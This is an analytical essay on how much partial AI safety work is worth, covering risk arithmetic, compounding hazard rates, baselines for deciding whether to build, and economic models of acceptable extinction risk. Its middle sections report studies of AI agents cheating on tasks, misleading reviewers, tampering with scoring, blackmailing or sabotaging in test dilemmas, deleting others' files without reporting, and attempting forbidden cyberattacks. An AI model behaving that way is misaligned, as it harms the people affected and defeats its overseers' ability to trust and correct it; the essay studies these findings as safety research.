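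Log odds are less useful for deciding how much to spend, because the expected number of lives saved depends on the change in probability. In the three examples, doubling the odds adds about 1, 17 and 1 percentage points. Someone who budgeted by bits alone would value the three gains equally.

A developer who does not know where on the curve humanity stands should average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the problem is hard and the probability of survival is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is easier and the probability is 50%. Doubling the odds of survival in both cases raises the average probability by about 2.5 percentage points, and nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from the less likely, easier case.

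Yudkowsky warns against planning as if a hopeful assumption were true just because everyone would be doomed if it were false. People who do this tend to add one convenient assumption after another, until they are planning for a world that almost certainly does not exist. The average above avoids this mistake because it still gives the hard case a 90% weight.

### Layers that fail together

Developers can try to reduce risk quickly by combining imperfect defences. Suppose an AI system's dangerous outputs must pass three layers of protection, each of which stops 90% of them. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A fourth layer would reduce it to 0.01%. Each new layer removes 90% of the remaining risk, which is only a tenth as much as the layer before it removed, but no part of the risk is irreducible.

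Now suppose that 1% of the time all the layers fail together, because of shared blind spots or a trick that works on all of them. The rest of the time they fail independently. The share that gets through is then:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099, or about 1.1%

This is 11 times the risk with independent layers, and almost all of it comes from the shared failure. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the risk only to about 1.01%, while halving the chance of shared failure would reduce it to about 0.6%. A developer who keeps adding similar layers will see the risk level off at 1% and may conclude that it can't go lower, although a different kind of defence could still reduce it.

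Barak's advice to put detection ahead of prevention is one way to add a different kind of defence. If a model only refuses dangerous requests, an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds, but if the developer also looks for suspicious users, the attacker has to avoid notice on every attempt. If each request has an independent 5% chance of exposing the attacker, 50 requests expose them about 92% of the time. Detection helps less if one successful request is enough to cause the catastrophe, or if the attacker is an AI system that understands the detector.

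### What safety work achieved in 2026

Nobody has measured how much effort reduces the risk of AI catastrophe, but researchers have measured how much various kinds of work reduce smaller failures. Some of the results from 2026 are impressive.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, devising training methods and sharing their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

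For each failure, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five tests without seeing the test questions. Chen and colleagues calculated how much each method closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one on each test. They combined the results so that a method that failed to improve any one score received a total of zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

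The best methods improved the models on all ten failures, including on an extra test that the agents had never worked on. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the agents. The humans had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, at about $4 per agent-hour, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. If safety research becomes this much cheaper, a developer can move much further along the effort curve on the same budget.

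Failures remained, and in two comparisons on sycophancy the complete group of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. More training data did not improve the scores, so the gains came from trying many methods.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The data that produced this score contained only about 2,400 examples. A laboratory might use one AI system to align its successor in a similar way, but the score covers only the same ten failures.

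The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both as the researcher and to check for cheating, so the two could share blind spots. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the checks caught.

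Kutasov and colleagues tested how different kinds of training data affected Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. The tests gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
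| No extra data | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Nearly tripling the best data on similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour from about 3% to about 1%. Two measurements are not enough to show whether returns were logarithmic or followed some other curve. The quality of the data mattered much more than the amount. With about 30 million tokens, misbehaviour fell to 15% or to 3% depending on what the examples contained, and three million tokens of advice to users worked as well as 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. A developer who measures effort only in dollars or tokens would miss most of these differences, because each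 method has its own effort curve. Switching to a better method can help far more than spending more on the old one.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the risk had fallen almost to zero, so the training also made the remaining problem harder to notice.

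The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

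OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although Gray Swan dates their reports only six days apart. According to the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026), the rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frequent cheating is clearly avoidable in current AI. However, the comparison does not show how much effort it takes to reduce cheating, because the models differ in many ways besides their developers' work on safety.

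The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher rates in July 2026 when it tested earlier models on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, across 475 runs each. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers blamed training and alignment methods. This is encouraging because developers can change their methods. But these tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the lower rates in December do not prove that the later models had improved.

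### From measurable failures to catastrophic ones

Chen and colleagues needed good tests to succeed. They point out that the agents have nothing to improve if a failure is new or too rare to show up in a test. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, where feedback is easier to get. A developer could then make steady progress on safety and still face a growing risk.

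A catastrophe would also require abilities that the tested models may not have. Kutasov and colleagues say that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks, and that their audits could not rule out catastrophic actions in other situations. Training that stops a weak model from attempting blackmail might not stop a stronger one from doing something its developers never thought to test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to fail in this way, with fatal results.

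Improvements do not always carry over even between today's tests. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden cyberattacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra, which did so well in Gray Swan's tests, is a later version. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, but a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks would not be enough to show this.

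Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over well and some hardly at all, but it suggests that their best results are not yet typical. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Reading what they write may therefore reveal fewer of their failures, so a falling failure rate could mean either that models are safer or that their failures are less visible.

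Bad behaviour, on the other hand, can carry over from small matters to large ones. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) draws the same connection in its headline. A high rate of cheating is therefore a good reason to worry about a model, but a low rate is a weaker reason to trust it. A model can behave well on ordinary tasks and still fail when the stakes or its opportunities are much greater.

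A developer can include this doubt in the estimate. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a new training method reduces measurable failures by 90%. If there is a 30% chance that the method reduces the catastrophic risk by the same proportion, and a 70% chance that it leaves that risk unchanged, the estimated risk falls to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10%, or 7.3%. A developer who assumed that the improvement carried over completely would estimate the risk at 1%.

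## Adding up the remaining risk over time

A risk estimate such as 7.3% means little without a time period. If 7.3% is the chance that a project ever causes a catastrophe, a catastrophe is unlikely. If it is the chance every year, the world has a 47% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a decade and about a 0.05% chance of avoiding it for a century.

A serious objection to partial safety is that if some risk always remains and the exposure never ends, catastrophe seems bound to happen eventually, and safety work can only delay it. Yampolskiy makes this objection with his comparison to perpetual motion. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he conceded that developers might do a good job with the next few models and that defenders could keep up for a while. But he expects the gap in ability to become too big eventually, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

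The comparison to a perpetual motion machine is only an analogy. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that does work forever without fuel, but no known law keeps the yearly risk from an AI system above some fixed level. Whether a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually depends on how the yearly risk changes.

### A constant yearly risk

The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period if none has happened before. If the hazard rate stays at r per year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>.

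| Yearly risk | Survive a decade | Survive a century | Survive a millennium | Expected time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 years |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 200 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |

The last column follows from a recursive argument. Let T be the expected number of years until the catastrophe, counting the year in which it happens. One year passes in any case. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives that year and faces the same expected wait again. So T = 1 + (1 − r)T, which gives T = 1/r, and halving the risk therefore doubles the expected time.

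With a constant hazard rate, the objection is right about the very long run, because the chance of survival in every row of the table eventually falls toward zero. It is much weaker over the periods most people plan for. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% adds about five percentage points to the chance of surviving a decade and 24 points to the chance of surviving a century, but less than one point over a millennium. A company that will retire a system after ten years should use the ten-year figure, as long as nothing equally dangerous replaces the system.

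The arithmetic holds even for very pessimistic estimates. A 99.99% chance of catastrophe within a century corresponds to a constant risk of about 8.8% a year. Halving that annual risk would make surviving the century about a hundred times likelier, raising the chance from 0.01% to about 1.1%, though catastrophe would still be very likely.

### When long-run survival is possible

The hazard rate can change over time. If the risks in successive years are r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub>, ..., the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − r<sub>2</sub>)(1 − r<sub>3</sub>)... For small risks this is close to e<sup>−S</sup>, where S is the sum of the yearly risks. The chance of surviving forever is above zero if S is finite and no single year is certain to be fatal, and zero otherwise.

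Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 1% and halves every ten years. The annual risks add up to 0.1 over the first decade, 0.05 over the second and 0.025 over the third, and their total never exceeds 0.2. The chance of surviving forever is therefore about e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 82%, even though the risk never reaches zero in any year.

The annual risk of extinction can fall towards zero while the sum of those risks grows without limit. Suppose the risk is 1% a year in the first decade, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. Humanity then has an even chance of lasting about 5,700 years and no chance of lasting forever.

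*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes the condition for surviving forever roughly as the world being on track to grow ever safer. The paper leaves out the risk of extinction from natural disasters, which an estimate it cites puts below 1 in 870,000 per year, so "forever" here means until something other than human technology ends humanity.

A yearly risk that nobody can lower, however small, makes the sum infinite. Suppose 0.01% a year is irreducible, on top of the risk that halves every decade. The chance of surviving a century is still about 81%, but over 10,000 years it falls to 30%. So even if someone proved that the yearly risk can never reach zero, we would learn little about the next century without knowing roughly how large the irreducible part is.

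Halving the starting risk from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of surviving forever from 82% to about 90%. Leaving the starting risk at 1% but making it halve every five years has almost the same effect. Safety work that speeds up later safety work can therefore be worth as much as work that lowers today's risk.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which lasts as long as a condition lasts, from step risk, which comes with a change from one condition to another. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk. If we have no way to deflect them, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. Step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

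A partial measure against a step risk has to work only once, while one against a state risk has to keep working. If switching on a new system carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, a measure that halves this raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90% and doesn't have to be repeated. If a measure halves a yearly risk of 1% but lapses after ten years, it adds only about five percentage points to the chance of surviving those years, and the old risk then returns.

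Many dangers combine state risk and transition risk. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) treats new dangerous technologies as adding to humanity's state risk, and possibly adding transition risks too. For example, introducing a technology might carry a one-time risk of 10%, and living with it a further risk of 0.1% a year.

| Measure | Survive a century | Survive a millennium |
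|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 33% |
| Halve the one-time risk | 86% | 35% |
| Halve the yearly risk | 86% | 55% |

The two measures are equally good over a century, but halving the yearly risk is far better over a millennium, provided people keep it halved the whole time.

### Whether AI risk compounds

The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of step risk. One argument is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stop others from changing that goal. A superintelligence that started with good goals would then protect them, so humanity would face the danger only once, when it built the system. Partial safety would be very valuable, because each percentage point of risk removed at the start would stay removed.

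Yampolskiy argues that the danger keeps coming back. A system that modifies itself, or designs a more advanced successor, has to solve the alignment problem again and could make a mistake, just as its human makers could. A system might also behave well for years and then fail in a situation unusual enough to break its good behaviour. It could take a long time to learn from experience whether a system is safe, because one that was misaligned from the start might not show it straight away.

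Even if AI risk does compound, catastrophe is not certain. Suppose each generation of AI builds the next, and each handover carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. After ten handovers, the chance of survival is 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if each generation is better at alignment than the last, so that the risk halves at every handover, the chance of surviving all of them is about 81%. Long-run survival therefore depends on how fast safety improves from one generation to the next. Safety does not always improve, as GPT-6 Astra's record on forbidden cyberattacks shows.

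A danger that outlasts the transition can also outweigh the danger of the transition itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the danger ends when AI development is complete, but 95.6% if a quarter of the final-state risk remains and then fades.

AI could also do damage without any single dangerous transition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a hypothesis by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The hazard rate would then rise over time even if each new harm were no worse than the last. Reducing the smaller harms early would lower the risk in every later year, so ordinary safety work would be worth more than its immediate effects suggest.

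### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that a civilisation enters when its technology becomes powerful enough to destroy it. On this view, existential risk is high now but will become low if humanity survives this period. Anyone who thinks today's risk is high and hopes for a very long future has to believe something like this, because if the yearly risk stayed high, catastrophe would become nearly certain over time.

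Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a mathematical model to ask how faster technological progress would affect the total risk. They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If society moves through every level twice as fast, it spends half as long at each one, and the total risk halves. If technology stops at a level where the hazard rate is above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In their example of a disaster that returned the world to 1924, the hazard rate might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

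That model does not explain why advanced technology should ever become safe. The next model adds a society that can give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and protecting their lives matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

In one version, the hazard rate is proportional to A<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>, where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and β is larger than α. Suppose α = 1, β = 2, and technology doubles. If people keep the same share, both their consumption and the hazard rate double. If they halve the share, their consumption stays at its original level and the hazard rate falls by half. Growth therefore allows people to become safer without consuming less, but only if they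 choose to use it for safety.

The result also assumes that safety can keep up with technology. In another example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule no matter how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. This is a worry for AI because alignment may improve more slowly than other abilities.

Step risk also weakens the case for speed. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, but going faster raises the total if running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous. The newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the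 paper's qualification that a trade-off between state and step risk can limit that rate.

### Thorstad's objection

Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that reducing existential risk has enormous value because so many future lives depend on it. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high and persistent risk weakens this argument, because if humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, preventing a catastrophe this century protects far fewer future lives on average.

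His simplest model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This is only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
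2. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, which comes to v/r.
3. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v.

Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century gains about 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for cutting it only this century. Thorstad also considers a future in which the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries. A 10% cut this century is then worth 0.5v when the risk is 20%, but 500v when it is 0.02%. In both cases, the higher the starting risk, the less a reduction is worth.

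The time of perils can restore a very large value, but Thorstad shows that this requires a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards. The table gives the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
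|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person should spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, survival is hopeless, and the money would be better spent enjoying the time left.

The value of partial safety therefore depends heavily on the disputed question of whether AI risk compounds. If AI brings a single dangerous century, followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, then by the same formula, the 10% cut is worth 20 centuries. If the danger continues for 50 centuries, the cut is worth 0.1 centuries.

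Thorstad doubts that the perils will end soon. People who consider today's risk high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. He grants that greater international unity or patience could help, but not enough. He also criticises an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives the risk, because most pessimists blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model, in which the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, answers this criticism.

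They have a weaker answer to Thorstad's worry about policy. Their optimistic results depend on society spending the right amount on safety, whereas he expects countries to underfund it because each bears only part of the risk and would prefer others to pay. He also leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the perils by managing other risks. That could greatly raise the value of getting AI right, but only if people could trust AI to manage those risks.

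His argument is about the distant future, so there is still a strong ordinary case for safety. Even if the risk stays at 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century of human existence, which would justify a lot of spending.

### Several risks at once

Other things besides AI could end humanity. If someone faces two independent risks of 90% each, the chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Halving one of them raises the chance of surviving that risk from 10% to 55%, but the chance of surviving both rises only to 5.5%. Without the other risk, the same measure would add 45 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 4.5.

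The gain from reducing one risk equals the improvement in the chance of surviving it, multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. Partial progress on AI is therefore worth more when nuclear weapons and pandemics are under control. Progress on one risk also makes progress on the others more valuable. With two risks of 90% each, halving both raises survival from 1% to about 30%, a gain of 29 percentage points, while halving only one adds 4.5.

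*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how to divide a budget when humanity must survive several risks. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%. Raising the second from 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%, although the improvement is eight times as large in percentage points. If money is equally effective against every risk, it should go first to the one humanity is least likely to survive.

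In a later experiment, 783 people in the United States divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three risks. They gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, as they should have. But they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chances of survival. Presenting the problem in other ways, including ones that emphasised survival, did not remove the pattern.

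The effect is small when all the risks are small. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, an extra percentage point on the first is worth only 10% more than an extra point on the second. A decision-maker who thinks AI is by far the largest danger and the others are low can come close to the right answer by looking at AI alone, but this doesn't work for someone who thinks several risks are very high.

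## Comparing partial safety with doing nothing, waiting and not building

A developer who knows how much risk will remain still has to decide what to compare it with. A 10% chance of catastrophe looks good if you expected 20%, but terrible if you could have had zero.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a powerful AI system. The numbers in this example are invented. A system that works is worth 10 units to the world, and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm. If the company builds without safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Safety work halves that chance but uses up one unit of value. If the company does the same work and also waits ten years, the chance falls to 4%, but the benefits are worth only 7 units because they arrive late.

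If nobody else can build such a system, proceeding with partial safety is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1, or −2. The first column of the table gives the value of each option in this case.

The other columns add a rival that will soon build the same system without safety work, at a 20% risk. In the second column, the first system built determines the outcome, perhaps because its owner can stop others from building dangerous ones. In the third, each system adds an independent risk, and a second system brings no extra benefit.

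| Option | Nobody else builds | A rival builds, and the first system settles the outcome | A rival builds, and every system adds risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed without safety work | −12 | −12 | −29.6 |
| Proceed with partial safety | −2 | −2 | −21.8 |
| Wait | 1.7 | −13 | −16.5 |
| Do not build | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Partial safety beats proceeding without safety work in every column, so Yampolskiy's claim that it is better than doing nothing holds. But partial safety is the best option only in the second column. The company should wait if nobody else builds, and stay out if every system adds risk, even though the rival will go ahead.

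The company may not know whether a rival exists. If it is unsure which of the first two columns describes its situation, waiting is best when the chance of a rival is below about 25%, and partial safety is best when the chance is higher. A company that stands to profit from building has a motive to put the chance above 25% and to believe that the second column applies rather than the third, so outsiders should ask for evidence on both points.

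### The nirvana fallacy and its mirror image

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in invention. Demsetz objected that Arrow was comparing real markets with an ideal arrangement that nobody could set up, when the useful comparison was with what a real government would do. He called Arrow's method the "nirvana" approach, and people now call this common mistake about baselines the nirvana fallacy.

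Someone commits it by rejecting partial safety in the second column because a 10% risk remains. That risk is awful, but the alternative there is the rival's 20%. Someone who says the company should wait until the risk is 4% also commits it, since the rival will not wait.

The opposite mistake is to call partial safety good because it beats doing nothing, when not building was also an option. A drunk driver who buckles up is safer than one who doesn't, but he could have taken a taxi. In the first column, a company could truthfully say that its safety work had halved the risk and gained the world 10 units, but the world would still be 2 units worse off than if the company had never started building.

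Yampolskiy says that partial safety is insufficient for superintelligence and proposes a ban instead. Because a ban is a real alternative, he does not commit the nirvana fallacy. His critics could reply that governments will never agree on a ban or enforce it. The disagreement is then about whether a ban is possible, which is unusually hard to settle because the answer depends partly on what governments expect of each other. A ban is impossible while each government expects the others to refuse, but it may become possible once enough of them expect agreement.

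### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm done by waiting for near-perfect safety is about driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled American road deaths under three policies, which allowed driverless cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

Kalra and Groves ran the model for hundreds of possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly the cars improved and people adopted them. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in every future, and in many it saved over half a million more.

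Cars that are only 10% safer do little good at first. If they did a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent about 400 deaths. The large gains come later, because the cars keep improving after they go on sale. Starting early means more of them are on the road when they become very safe.

The robotaxi company Waymo now has a long enough record to compare with these thresholds. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That would satisfy a regulator who applied RAND's 75% threshold, but one who insisted on 90% would still keep the cars off the road and leave the driving to people, who crash more.

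The comparison is rough, because RAND modeled deaths and Waymo's figure is for injury crashes. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of human driving would produce only about three fatal accidents, too few to show whether Waymo has cut deaths by 82%. Waymo's record also can't show that 10% was the right threshold, because we can't compare it with what would have happened if thousands of slightly better cars had gone on sale years earlier.

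Kalra and Groves's reasoning depends on the harm from a car crash being limited. A crash kills a few people, investigators can find the cause, and engineers can correct every other car. In November 2026, for instance, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure. Waymo paused freeway rides across the country and kept operating on city streets. Over millions of trips, losses also come close to their expected value, so a regulator who estimates the average correctly can roughly predict the actual losses.

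Releasing cars early makes them safer because people can correct problems in the next version. That reasoning doesn't apply to an irreversible catastrophe, which would leave nobody to make the corrections. Releasing a superintelligence early could cause such a catastrophe.

Many AI failures resemble car crashes. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice or an agent deletes the wrong file, people can notice, compensate the victim and fix the system. If a system can fail only in such ways, waiting until it is nearly perfect allows harm that earlier use would have prevented, as in RAND's estimate. A developer who relies on the RAND result should first show that people could recover from the worst failure.

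### How much extinction risk growth could justify

For a system that might cause extinction, the first question is whether any benefit could justify the risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. In an earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets out a choice between never using advanced AI and using it immediately. Using it raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10%, but carries a one-time chance that everyone dies at the start.

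The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Economists use a number called utility to measure how well off someone is. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and the utility of a year of life today at 6, because Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000, about six times the average person's annual consumption.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, however rich people already are. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, utility is 6 + ln c. Jones gives each future year about 2% less weight than the one before, partly for impatience and partly because people die of other causes. The weighted average of utility over the whole future is then 7 without AI and 11 with it. If δ is the risk of extinction, AI is worth using as long as

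(1 − δ) × 11 > 7

which allows a risk of up to 36%. Jones calculates 35% for a utility function that is almost logarithmic.

With more risk aversion, utility has a ceiling. One common version, 7 − 1/c, is also 6 today but never exceeds 7, even with infinite consumption. Average utility is 6.5 without AI and about 6.83 with it, so the acceptable risk falls to 4.9%. People in this model already have most of the utility that consumption can give them, and AI only gets them the rest sooner.

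The parameter γ in the table measures how sharply extra consumption loses its value.

| Utility | Ceiling | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | Very high | 35% | 57% |
| More risk-averse (γ = 2) | 7 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Most risk-averse (γ = 3) | 6.5 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones's (2025) slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarise the results as a 33% risk with logarithmic utility and 2% or less with γ of 2 or 3. The working paper's 4.9% is somewhat higher, but the pattern is the same.

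The values in the last column are much higher because the ceiling does not apply to longer lives. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 years to 200. A person who might otherwise die of cancer can reasonably accept one risk of death to reduce another. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on medicine than on wealth, and a developer who promises only faster growth has a weak case for taking a large risk.

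In the model, people who give more weight to the distant future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the risk they accept can exceed 90%, because all future generations would live longer too.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a far stricter limit. Their baseline assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year, much more than Jones assumes, yet they find that society should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but comes later, they would accept AI only if humanity had at least 196 years before extinction. If the risk keeps rising as people consume more, they would never accept AI.

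They attribute most of this to the ceiling on utility. With logarithmic utility and everything else unchanged, their limit rises from 0.28% to 45%. But a ceiling alone cannot explain why their limit differs from Jones's. Their baseline is less risk-averse than his version with γ = 2 and assumes faster growth, so it should allow a risk above 4.9%.

The rest of the difference comes from the value placed on being alive. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where consumption is just enough to survive. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount, which puts utility at 99.5% of its ceiling. Even infinite wealth could add only half a per cent, so people should risk little to get it. The same numbers make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption.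 Using his value in their model, with the same growth, discounting and risk aversion, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

Jones's value of life fits how people trade money against small risks to themselves, so a 0.28% limit is stricter than those preferences imply, though it could still be right for other reasons. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should accept less risk than he calculates.

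In these models, if safety work reduces a project's extinction risk from 10% to 4%, the project becomes acceptable with γ = 2 but remains unacceptable with γ = 3. Whether the reduction justifies going ahead depends on the highest acceptable risk, which ranges from below 1% to above a third under reasonable assumptions.

### Gambling with other people's lives

Jones imagines a planner who chooses on behalf of everyone. Growiec and Prettner do too, but they point out that the choice will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be far more willing to take such risks than the average person.

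The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this makes the gamble wrong. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. The model's benefits are much greater than five minutes saved, but eight billion lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and the people at risk have not been asked, as the passengers were.

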